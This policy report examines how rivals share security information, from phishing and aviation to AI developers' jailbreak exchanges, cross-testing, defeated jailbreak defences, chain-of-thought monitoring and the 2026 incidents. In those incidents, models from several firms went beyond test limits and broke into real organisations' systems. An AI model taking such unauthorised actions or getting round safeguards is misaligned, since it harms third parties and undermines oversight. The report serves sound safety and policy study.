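Some of the best evidence on the harm done by withholding information about attacks comes from phishing, in which criminals build a copy of a bank's website and email people a link to it. Banks hire specialist companies to get the fake sites removed. These take-down companies compete, and in 2008 they did not share their lists of fake sites.

Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing*, obtained six months of lists of phishing sites from several sources, including two take-down companies. The companies gave their lists to the researchers but not to each other, so Moore and Clayton could see when one company knew about a fake site that imitated a client of the other, and how long that site lasted.

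The anti-phishing companies each had roughly 50 to 100 banks as clients, according to Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, and more than a third of the pages imitating those banks were unknown to the company hired to remove them. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a summary on a blog where the researchers write, reports that a site lasted about five days longer if the responsible company never learned of it, and about two days longer if the company found out after someone else had.

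Fake sites on free web hosting lasted an average of 4.3 hours when the responsible party knew about them (240 sites) and 114.7 hours when it didn't (155 sites), according to Clayton and Moore's slides, *Co-operating to tackle "phishing"?* (2008). The median for the unknown sites was only 29 hours, so a minority of very long-lived sites accounts for much of the difference.

The slides also estimate how much money the fake sites put at risk over six months and how much would have been at risk if the companies had shared their lists.

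| Banks served by | At risk without sharing | At risk with sharing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | $276 million | $113 million | 59% |
| Company B | $32 million | $28.5 million | 11% |

The published estimate for both companies together was $326 million a year. This is money at risk, not money stolen, and the researchers called the underlying model "rough and ready". The comparison of lifetimes isn't a randomised experiment. A site that one company misses may be better hidden than most, and so might have lasted longer even if the company had known about it. But a company can't ask for the removal of a site it doesn't know about, and the gap is large, so better hiding probably explains only part of it.

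The table also suggests why the companies did not cooperate. Company A's clients had far more to gain than company B's, so B had little incentive to give its list away. Clayton and Moore thought the difference might be more because A's clients were larger banks, which attract more attacks, than because B was better at its job.

Eric Olson, a vice president at the take-down company Cyveillance, argued that compulsory sharing would make matters worse. In reply to the blog post, he wrote that finding fake sites takes technology, staff and expertise, and that a company that has to give the results to weaker competitors will put its money into something else. Banks would then have only the least competent companies to choose from. This is the free-riding problem as seen by the firm whose work others would use, and an AI developer with an expensive security team could make the same argument.

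In Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?*, Moore accepted that free riding was a concern but doubted it would drive out all the best companies. He proposed a members-only club in which companies that receive more than they give pay a finder's fee. Suppose 500 fake sites imitate a client of company A, which finds 400 of them while company B finds the other 100. Another 500 imitate a client of B, which finds 300 while A finds the other 200. A has given B 200 useful sites and received 100, so B pays A for the difference of 100. A company that invests in detection can then earn money from the sites its competitors miss.

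Payment creates new ways to cheat. A company could copy a site from the shared list and claim to have found it independently, so Moore suggested planting decoys that appear nowhere else. Readers pointed out that a company might also pad its contributions with untested addresses, or create fake sites and report them as discoveries. Padding would be tempting in AI, because a language model can produce thousands of slightly different jailbreaks in an afternoon. A club of developers would have to pay for distinct methods that work, which takes more judgement than counting web addresses. Another reader, from the security company PhishLabs, noted that many take-down companies get data under contracts that forbid them to share it.

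Competitors can overcome these problems. Anti-virus companies have exchanged samples of suspicious code since the early 1990s. In October 2009, when a criminal group called Avalanche had become a major source of phishing, security companies and the firms whose customers it targeted met in Seattle and began to share data they had kept private. Fake sites came down much faster afterwards, according to a researcher quoted in Computerwoche's *Report blames 'Avalanche' group for most phishing*. This is only one participant's impression, but it suggests that a common enemy can quickly change companies' minds about sharing. The banks could have forced the change earlier, since they were paying for the service and stood to gain most. Large business customers might be able to put similar pressure on AI developers.

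### How much do security firms' lists overlap?

The coverage example assumed that each firm detects 30% of attacks. Nobody knows the true figure in computer security because there is no complete list of attacks, but researchers can measure how much companies' lists overlap. Bouwman and colleagues compared data from two leading threat intelligence vendors, whose subscriptions typically cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. They gained access because one of the researchers interned at an organisation that subscribed to both.

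The researchers compared the threat indicators that the two vendors published from 2013 to 2018 for 22 groups of attackers that both claimed to track. On average, only 2.8% of the network addresses, 4.0% of the website domains and 2.5% of the digital fingerprints of malicious files appeared on both vendors' lists. When an indicator appeared on both, the second vendor usually published it more than a month after the first, although that result is based on only 44 indicators.

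A low overlap means that pooling would add a great deal, and perhaps that each vendor sees very little. If two vendors independently detect the same share p of an attacker's indicators, the overlap as a share of everything that either detects is

p / (2 − p).

A detection rate of 30% would produce an overlap of about 18%. An overlap of 4% implies a detection rate below 8%, so combining the two lists would nearly double what a customer can see. The vendors' detections may not be independent, though. If one vendor has most of its customers in Europe and the other in Asia, each could detect a larger share and their lists could still have little in common. Some indicators may also be wrong, which would lower the overlap because two vendors are unlikely to make the same mistake.

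Recipients do not always want more data. For the paper *A different cup of TI?*, researchers interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid threat intelligence. The interviewees worried less about gaps in coverage than about their analysts' time, and preferred a small, well-checked list to a long one full of false alarms. The paper also quotes an interviewee at an oil and gas company who often heard about threats earlier from a network of companies in the same industry than from paid vendors. An AI developer would probably also get more use from a short explanation of how an attack worked and how to recognise it than from a monthly file of 10,000 suspicious account names.

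The Cyber Threat Coalition (CTC), a volunteer community that formed during the COVID-19 pandemic, is a more direct test of sharing. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) checked whether existing defences already covered the domains on the CTC's blocklist when it listed them. They covered 58.4% of the domains overall, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. A domain can be missing from existing defences because it is harmless, so at most 74.9% of the COVID-19 domains were dangerous ones that those defences had missed. The community added most where the threat was new. Methods of attacking AI models change quickly, so developers may face new threats much of the time.

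Paid and free data both have quality problems. *Reading the Tea leaves* (2019) compared a broad range of public and commercial sources and found significant limitations in using them for their stated purposes.

### A free system that lost its users

The US government has tried to encourage sharing by making it free, automatic and legally safer. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs Automated Indicator Sharing, which passes threat indicators between companies and government agencies in real time. In 2015, Congress protected companies from some lawsuits over such sharing.

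In September 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, reported that the number of participants had fallen to its lowest level since 2017. The number of indicators that passed through the service fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because a major federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns. The inspector general also found that CISA had no plan for recruiting and keeping the organisations that supplied the data.

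The loss of one large contributor could do so much damage because a few members supplied most of the service's material. AI developers could face the same risk, since there are so few of them. The same office had already reported in 2020 that the information often lacked the context recipients needed to act on it, which fits what Bouwman and colleagues heard in their interviews. The value of the shared information may have fallen by less than the 93% drop in volume, because some of the missing indicators may have been useless. Still, organisations don't usually leave a free service they find helpful, and legal protection and good software were evidently not enough to keep them.

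### What aviation has that AI lacks

Airlines compete for passengers, but they have shared safety information for decades. An accident in 1974, before this sharing began, shows why it matters. On 1 December, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. The crew reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

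The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA began to collect the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has no power to punish pilots. It removes identifying details before it releases a report, and the FAA has agreed not to use the reports as evidence against the people who send them. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty too. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes. The system has received about two million reports.

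The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which dates from 1997, goes further by having airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies study accidents and incidents together, agree on which changes would prevent the most deaths, and commit to making them. Its first goal was to reduce the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80% in ten years, and it reported a fall of 83% by 2008. Aircraft and equipment also improved during those years. One important advance, which the FAA made compulsory on airliners, was a system that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. The record is strong evidence that rivals can cooperate on safety for a long time, but we can't tell from it how many lives the sharing itself saved.

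AI developers lack several of the conditions that made this possible. The most important is probably a neutral body that collects reports, together with a regulator that has promised not to punish the people who send them. The Frontier Model Forum can pass information between its members, but those members are the competitors themselves, and it can't make promises on behalf of a regulator or a court. The US also has no equivalent of the FAA for AI that can turn a lesson from one developer's accident into a requirement for all of them. Pilots have a personal reason to report because doing so can protect their licences, whereas an engineer at an AI company who reports a mistake to outsiders gets no such protection and may lose his job.

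Aviation also has more stable technology. Two airlines that fly the same model of Boeing can use each other's findings almost directly, and the aircraft will be in service for decades. AI developers build different models and replace them within months, so a detailed finding about one may not apply to another and may soon be out of date. Aviation authorities have had time to agree on definitions. Air traffic controllers know how far apart two aircraft should be, so they can tell exactly when two have come too close, but AI developers have no settled measure of how close a model came to causing harm.

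A plane crash can scare passengers off flying with any airline, so every airline has a reason to help prevent its rivals' accidents. The effect seems weaker in AI. Waymo expanded after Cruise's accident, and a developer might hope to win customers from a rival in trouble. Gordon and colleagues deliberately left this possibility out of their model, noting that it would be another reason not to share.

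The other big difference is that attackers can read what AI developers publish. NASA can publish its database because a description of a confusing approach to an airport helps pilots without making the approach more dangerous. A public database of working jailbreaks would help attackers, so developers have to restrict who receives it, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the system works.

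Accidents without an attacker are closer to the aviation model. If an AI agent escapes its test environment, its developer could often say which control failed without revealing much else to criminals or rivals. That warning could help other developers, as United's report could have helped TWA.

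## What do AI developers share today, and through which channels?

AI developers exchange some safety information, though they have no equivalent of NASA's reporting system. Their most formal channel is an agreement among the members of the Frontier Model Forum. Some developers have tested one another's models, written papers together and shared information about companies that copy their work. The US government has proposed but not yet created a centre for sharing information about AI threats, and has opened a clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds in ordinary software.

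### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum launched in July 2023 with a mandate to create secure ways of sharing information, but its members did not sign an agreement until March 2025. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent much of the year before working out with its members' experts and lawyers what the companies could share and what legal protection they needed. It also tried smaller exchanges, such as notifying researchers at other firms about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing.

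All six members signed. Sharing is voluntary and confined to them, so developers outside the Forum don't receive the warnings.

The agreement covers vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats from people who try to break into or manipulate a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum limits the exchange to serious risks to national security and public safety, particularly advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to write racist jokes probably falls outside the agreement, as does a chatbot's tendency to encourage a user's delusions, although many more people are likely to encounter that than a weapons plot. The Forum argues that a narrow scope brings together teams building defences against the same risks and spares them a flood of reports they can't use. This fits what the security professionals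 interviewed by Bouwman and colleagues wanted from paid threat intelligence.

Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards, preparing for incidents and generating training examples that fix a known safety gap. For example, if Google sends OpenAI prompts that get past Google's filter on questions about pathogens, OpenAI may try them on its own models, train a model to refuse them and look for accounts that have used similar ones. It may not use them to make its model better at biology, or tell customers that Google's filter was weak.

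This limit could be hard to enforce, because the same material can serve both purposes. Examples that teach a model to recognise a sophisticated cyberattack may also teach it how such an attack works. The Forum says its legal and technical systems keep the exchange confidential, protect members' intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law. In its public accounts of the agreement, the Forum does not explain how it would detect misuse or what would happen to a member that broke the rules.

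### What the members have exchanged

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are requests in biology or cybersecurity that could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May the Forum said that the first year of sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

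The Forum makes these claims about its own programme, and no outside researcher appears to have measured the programme's effects. Neither account gives the number of jailbreaks members exchanged or names a safeguard that improved as a result. The Forum could publish some useful figures without helping attackers, such as how many shared jailbreaks worked on the recipient's models, how many were new to the recipient, and how long the recipient took to block them. The second figure would give some idea of how much members' discoveries differ, and sharing adds little if they all find the same attacks.

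Members also need to decide which reports to deal with first, and companies have used different scales to rate jailbreaks. In November 2026 the Forum published a draft of a common scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares to the system that security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. Each jailbreak gets four scores from 0 to 3:

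- how much it adds to what an attacker could already do;
- how wide a range of attacks it works for;
- how easy it is to use;
- how easy it is to discover.

The first score matters most. A jailbreak that helps someone overwhelm a website with traffic scores 0 if it works no better than the services already for sale on the black market. One that gives the attacker roughly the abilities of a model with no safeguards scores 3. The score depends on what other tools exist at the time, so the same jailbreak could score lower in 2028 than in 2026 even if it is just as harmful to its victims. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

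A common scale could also reduce free riding, because a member can't easily claim to have contributed its share if it submits a thousand jailbreaks that all score 0.

The Forum said in February that it planned to extend sharing to other companies, beginning with frontier developers outside its membership, and to open more channels with governments. In May it was still working on both. In June its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee that many developers already have voluntary one-to-one channels with the US government, including with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He asked policymakers to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones, and to clarify when information that a company volunteers to an agency might become public, since a company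 that fears disclosure may share less.

### Testing a rival's models

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models earlier that summer. Each company gave the other access through its API, the interface that lets other software use a model, and relaxed some of the models' external safeguards. The tests therefore showed more of how the models themselves behaved.

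Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mostly in simulated situations. It looked for flattery, cooperation with misuse, attempts at self-preservation and the ability to undermine safety checks. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as, or better than, Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with dangerous tasks, such as making drugs or planning an attack.

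OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, invented facts and deception. The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models also declined to answer up to 70% of factual questions, which kept their errors down but made them less useful. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions and got more wrong.

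The exercise gave each company an assessment by people who had not built the model and had no reason to rate it too favorably. It was not a fair comparison, because each company had developed its tests with its own models in mind, and a test that works well on one model may give misleading results on another. The results also came a little late for OpenAI, which had already released GPT-5. Both companies published their findings, whereas the Forum's members do not publish the flaws they exchange, but it is hard to know which later improvements the tests contributed to.

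The companies cooperated without generally trusting each other. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's wider access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken the terms of service, but said it would still allow safety evaluations.

A year later, the two companies were reportedly negotiating a more formal, legally binding agreement to test each other's commercially available models and keep none of the data (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*). The Information first reported the agreement, which the companies had not completed by late September. Tests of models already on sale would come too late to prevent accidents inside a developer's own laboratory.

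### Research by people from rival firms

Researchers at competing companies also publish papers together. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), more than 40 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argued that developers can catch some bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They warned that certain kinds of training could make this reasoning harder to read or a less accurate account of how the model reaches its answer, and urged developers to check for this as they build new models. Public agreement among researchers from several rivals helps because a developer that acted on the warning alone might give up a small advantage.

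*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by another group drawn from the same three companies and elsewhere, examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks. For most of these defences, the original papers reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. These results are useful to any company about to spend money on one of those defences, including companies outside the Forum.

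Joint research has occasionally led to a fix that outsiders can see. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), by Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind and colleagues at several institutions, including an OpenAI researcher, showed how to recover part of a commercial model through carefully chosen queries. For less than $20, the researchers extracted the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. They told the companies whose services were vulnerable, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. Few other cases provide such clear public evidence that one developer's knowledge improved another's security.

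Papers can take months to write, and researchers leave out the most dangerous details because attackers can read them. Papers work best for sharing general lessons that will still be true after the models have changed.

### Cooperation against copying

Adversarial distillation has led rivals to cooperate against particular competitors. The Hindustan Times reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information about the practice through the Forum. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Anthropic and Google declined to comment.

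Anthropic had published the most detailed description of the problem two months earlier, in *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks*. It accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these, Moonshot for about 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. The three mainly targeted Claude's abilities in reasoning, programming and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

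These figures suggest why developers benefit from sharing. On average, each account held fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could produce in a few weeks, so many of the accounts might have looked normal on their own. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for connections between accounts, such as shared payment methods and coordinated timing. In some cases, other companies confirmed seeing the same people behave in the same way on their platforms. Anthropic also said it was passing technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities.

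This is one company's account of its competitors. Google has also reported a rise in attempts to extract its models' abilities, but the Hindustan Times notes that none of the three American developers has shown how much of China's progress depends on distillation. Counts of suspicious requests reflect the effort to copy a model and don't measure how much the copy improved.

Meserole told Congress that if someone copies a model through distillation and openly releases the copy without the original's safeguards, anyone can use its abilities for an attack. Distillation can also help a rival state's developers catch up, which may benefit hackers linked to that state. Uncertainty about antitrust law reportedly limits how much information AI developers share with each other about distillation.

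### A standards body for frontier developers

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind, its two closest rivals, about safety more generally. Chris Lehane, its head of global policy, said OpenAI had been working with them for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit. He compared this to how airlines help one another with safety.

The talks were mostly about standards and testing, and began with the standards body that Demis Hassabis had proposed in July. Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* reports that under his plan, industry would pay for the body, independent experts would staff it and the government would oversee it. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

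By late September the three companies were planning to launch the body without government oversight, and hoped to do so by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its proposed name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Leaving out the government would remove much of what makes FINRA effective. US law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. A body created by three companies could invite other developers to submit their models but could not compel them to.

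The body could still improve the flow of information. A developer might tell a neutral tester about a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, even if it would never tell a competitor, and the tester could then check other companies' models for the same ability. But rivals might not accept the body as neutral. The head of the Canadian developer Cohere has accused the largest American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

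### Flaws that outsiders find

People outside AI companies discover many of the flaws in their systems. In 2023, a group of academics and Google DeepMind researchers found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat a single word forever, sometimes began to print text from its training data, including real people's contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August, gave the company 90 days to respond, and published their findings in late November. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, has been common in software security for decades.

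Shayne Longpre and more than 30 colleagues from software security, machine learning, law and policy argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that flaw reporting for general-purpose AI lags far behind reporting for ordinary software. Someone who finds a jailbreak may post it on social media, where attackers can see it, or tell only one developer even though it works on several developers' models. Others say nothing because a company's terms of service may forbid the testing that revealed the flaw, and they could lose their accounts or face legal action.

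Longpre and colleagues propose three changes. The first is a standard report that identifies the system and version, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, a useful report would also estimate how often the flaw appears. The second is for developers to run disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and promise not to punish researchers who test in good faith. The third is shared infrastructure that would send each report to everyone the flaw affects, including other developers and the companies that build products on their models.

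The last proposal is the most relevant to sharing among rivals. Developers already pay outsiders for some jailbreaks, but these payments don't ensure that anyone else hears about them. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that could defeat its biological safeguards across a set of ten questions, and required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering everything they found. The agreement kept the jailbreak from attackers, but it also prevented participants from warning Google or Anthropic, so those companies' users were protected only if OpenAI chose to share the jailbreak, perhaps through the Forum.

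An alliance that includes Nvidia has proposed a channel for reporting incidents as well as flaws. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that more than 120 technology organisations published plans in August for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, notify affected organisations, and study together which controls had failed. They could then publish tests, detection rules and guidance for others to reuse. The draft requires independent governance so that no single company could control the findings. SAFE was still a proposal, open to public comment, but its emphasis on learning from near misses without assigning blame is closer to the aviation model than anything the Forum has described.

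### Flaws in models and flaws in software

The phrase "AI vulnerability" can refer to a flaw in a model, such as a jailbreak, or to a flaw that a model finds in other software. For example, Claude might discover that a malformed request can crash a bank's payment system.

The break-in at Hugging Face involved both kinds. The maker of the network software that OpenAI's models exploited could repair the flaw for every customer at once, but nobody could repair the models' readiness to exploit it with a software update. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, told Muncaster that in such cases "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". A developer can retrain the model or restrict its access, but it can't be certain that the behaviour has gone.

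In July 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds. President Trump had ordered it in June, as AI models became able to find flaws faster than people could fix them. Banks, utilities, AI developers and security companies can use it to avoid searching for the same flaws twice. According to Mondaq, the Treasury, the Defense Department and CISA manage the clearinghouse. CISA is the cybersecurity agency that runs Automated Indicator Sharing.

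Gold Eagle receives reports of suspected flaws, removes duplicates, checks that the flaws are real and ranks them by urgency. It then uses CISA's existing disclosure platform to inform the people who can fix them. Ranking matters because a model can report more flaws in a day than a small company could fix in a year. Companies still have to report cyberattacks through the usual incident-reporting channels.

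It isn't clear exactly who takes part in the clearinghouse, because the White House did not name any participants. Hadas Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, quotes the White House's description of them as "open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies". Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* cites Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as saying that they include developers of open-source AI models. These are very different groups, since open-source software often depends on unpaid volunteers, while the American companies that offer open AI models include Meta and Nvidia.

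An AI developer that reports to Gold Eagle mostly helps software makers and their customers. The developer may benefit too, because it runs much of the same software, but it won't learn from Gold Eagle about jailbreaks that work on its own models. So Gold Eagle is not a substitute for the Forum's agreement, even though officials describe both as sharing information about AI vulnerabilities.

### The government's other plans

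A year before Gold Eagle opened, the Trump administration proposed a channel more like the Forum's. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security. It would be the first such center to serve a technology instead of a sector such as banking or water. Cybersecurity Dive expected it to help AI companies exchange information about threats, including vulnerabilities in models, and warn the government about them.

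In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a draft plan for an AI information-sharing center was still moving through the government and that he knew of no launch date. There was no sign of a launch by late 2026. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026), officials wanted to avoid duplicating what private companies already did.

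Some existing groups doubt that the centre is necessary. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the ISAC for information technology companies (IT-ISAC), argues for using the centres that already exist, and Meserole made a similar case to Congress for existing channels. IT-ISAC and Meserole both speak for organisations that a new centre might displace. But the decline of Automated Indicator Sharing suggests that they have a point, because a new channel is of little use unless the companies with the best information contribute to it.

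Developers can also show the government a model before they release it. Trump's order in June called for a voluntary system under which companies would submit advanced models for review up to 30 days before a wider release. In September, Scripps News described the process as opaque because the government had not published its rules or the criteria for which models it covers. Such a review could alert officials to a dangerous new capability, but other developers would not automatically learn about it.

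The most recent effort comes from the White House's AI task force, which formally adopted its charter in October 2026 (Ashley Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). In November its vice chair, Emil Michael, told members about progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, members also discussed how to encourage critical infrastructure operators to disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences.

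If one set of standards covers both reporting and sharing, the task force will have to keep the duty to report from discouraging sharing, a problem the Forum warned about. The task force may also lack useful experience. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found that CISA was missing from public discussions of the group, and experts told him this could make it harder to work with infrastructure operators.

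When officials met the companies that had signed the White House's accord on 3 December, they agreed on dates for other commitments. The companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal controls in place a month later. The White House's statement, as CNA reported it, did not mention any commitment by the companies to share information with one another.

The table lists the main channels as of early December 2026. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, the 2015 law that protects some sharing of threat information, was due to expire that month.

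| Channel | Participants | Content | Legal basis | Public evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Its six members | Jailbreaks and other model flaws, threats, dangerous capabilities | Voluntary agreement among the members | The Forum's own account, without figures |
| Cross-testing (2025) | OpenAI and Anthropic | Results of safety tests on each other's models | Agreement between the two companies | Both published their findings; effect on later models unknown |
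| Joint research | Researchers at rival firms, universities and institutes | General methods, attacks and warnings | Ordinary publication | Published papers; OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after one of them |
| Cooperation on distillation | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Signs of accounts that copy models | Forum agreement, within uncertain antitrust limits | Anthropic's account of three campaigns |
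| Disclosure by outsiders | Researchers and individual developers | Model flaws | Each developer's own policy | Individual published cases |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Standards, and possibly test results | Not yet established | None yet |
| SAFE | Proposed by more than 120 organisations | AI incidents and near misses | Draft proposal | None yet |
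| AI-ISAC | Proposed for AI companies, infrastructure operators and government | AI security threats | Recommendation in the AI Action Plan | None; not launched |
| Gold Eagle | Government, AI developers, software and infrastructure companies | Software flaws that AI finds | Executive Order 14409; the 2015 law may protect participants | Launched, but no independent assessment known |
| Task force standards | AI developers and government | Safety incidents and cybersecurity information | Still in preparation | None yet |

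## What did the incidents of 2026 show about information that travelled late?

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all learned that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. Some of the break-ins were months old by then. Developers run these tests to measure how much damage a model could do, so they switch off many of the public versions' safeguards. The models are supposed to attack only imaginary targets. Because the tests went wrong at four rival companies within a few months, comparing the dates gives some idea of what earlier sharing could have prevented.

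### A chain of discoveries

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. OpenAI's models were in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not whose. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer the day after the announcement to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

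An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's security team to some stolen Hugging Face credentials. When the team told Hugging Face about them on 20 July, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with an intruder. This was how OpenAI found out that it was responsible for the intrusion, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which drew on OpenAI's talk at a security conference. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies had been in touch three days earlier without making the connection.

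OpenAI announced its part on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. By 24 July, Anthropic had found that Claude had got into the real systems of three organisations during tests built by Irregular, a company that checks models for several developers (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

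Irregular then told the other developers. It notified OpenAI of a similar case on 29 July, and OpenAI (2026) made the case public on 4 August. Meta confirmed its own case a day later, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular also told Google at the end of July, but Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies only after the Wall Street Journal reported it in September. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google made sure the three companies knew but saw no need for a public announcement because the model had not damaged them.

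Two more cases became known in August. While collecting records for an outside investigation, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, that its first search had missed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, disclosed that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had gone beyond the limits of a test in late July and taken unauthorised actions on the internet.

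The table marks dates missing from these accounts as unknown. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, Google said it had notified the authorities but did not say when.

| Case | Unauthorised access | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Notice to government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | Done, date unknown | Unknown | September |
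| Anthropic, first three cases | From April | 24 July | 27 July; one not reached by 30 July | Unknown | 30 July |
| Google, three companies | May | End of July | Done, date unknown | Done, date unknown | 18 September |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | Unknown | 21 July |
| AISI's test of OpenAI and Anthropic models | 25–28 July | 28 July, by AISI | Unknown; OpenAI told on 3 August | AISI is a government body | 4 August |
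| OpenAI, in Irregular's tests | Unknown | 29 July | Done, date unknown | Unknown | 4 August |
| Meta | Unknown | Late July | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August |

These dates give the following delays, with ranges where only the month is known.

| Case | From access to discovery | From discovery to notice | From discovery to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth case | 6 to 8 months | Unknown | At most 7 weeks |
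| Anthropic, first three cases | 85 to 114 days for the earliest | 3 days | 6 days |
| Google, three companies | 2 to 3 months | Unknown | About 7 weeks |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 9 days from the start | Same day | 1 day |
| AISI's test | Up to 3 days | 6 days, to OpenAI | 7 days |
| OpenAI, in Irregular's tests | Unknown | Unknown | 6 days |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | About a week |

Incidents usually took longer to discover than to disclose once discovered, where both delays are known. Anthropic took about three months to notice its April break-in, then three days to start telling the people affected. For most of that time, it couldn't have told them because it didn't know about the break-in.

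### One tester, four developers

All four developers had used the same outside tester, Irregular. Its paper *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the incidents its customers disclosed to a single underlying problem. Irregular had invented a company as a target without realising that the name matched a real but little-known website. The test environment also had a working internet connection, although developers had told their models that there was none. In a small fraction of runs, models targeted the real site.

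Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each describe a case in which an invented target shared its name with a real organisation. Irregular says models from a few of its customers were involved in this case, so several rivals' models probably attacked the same organisation. None of the companies has named it.

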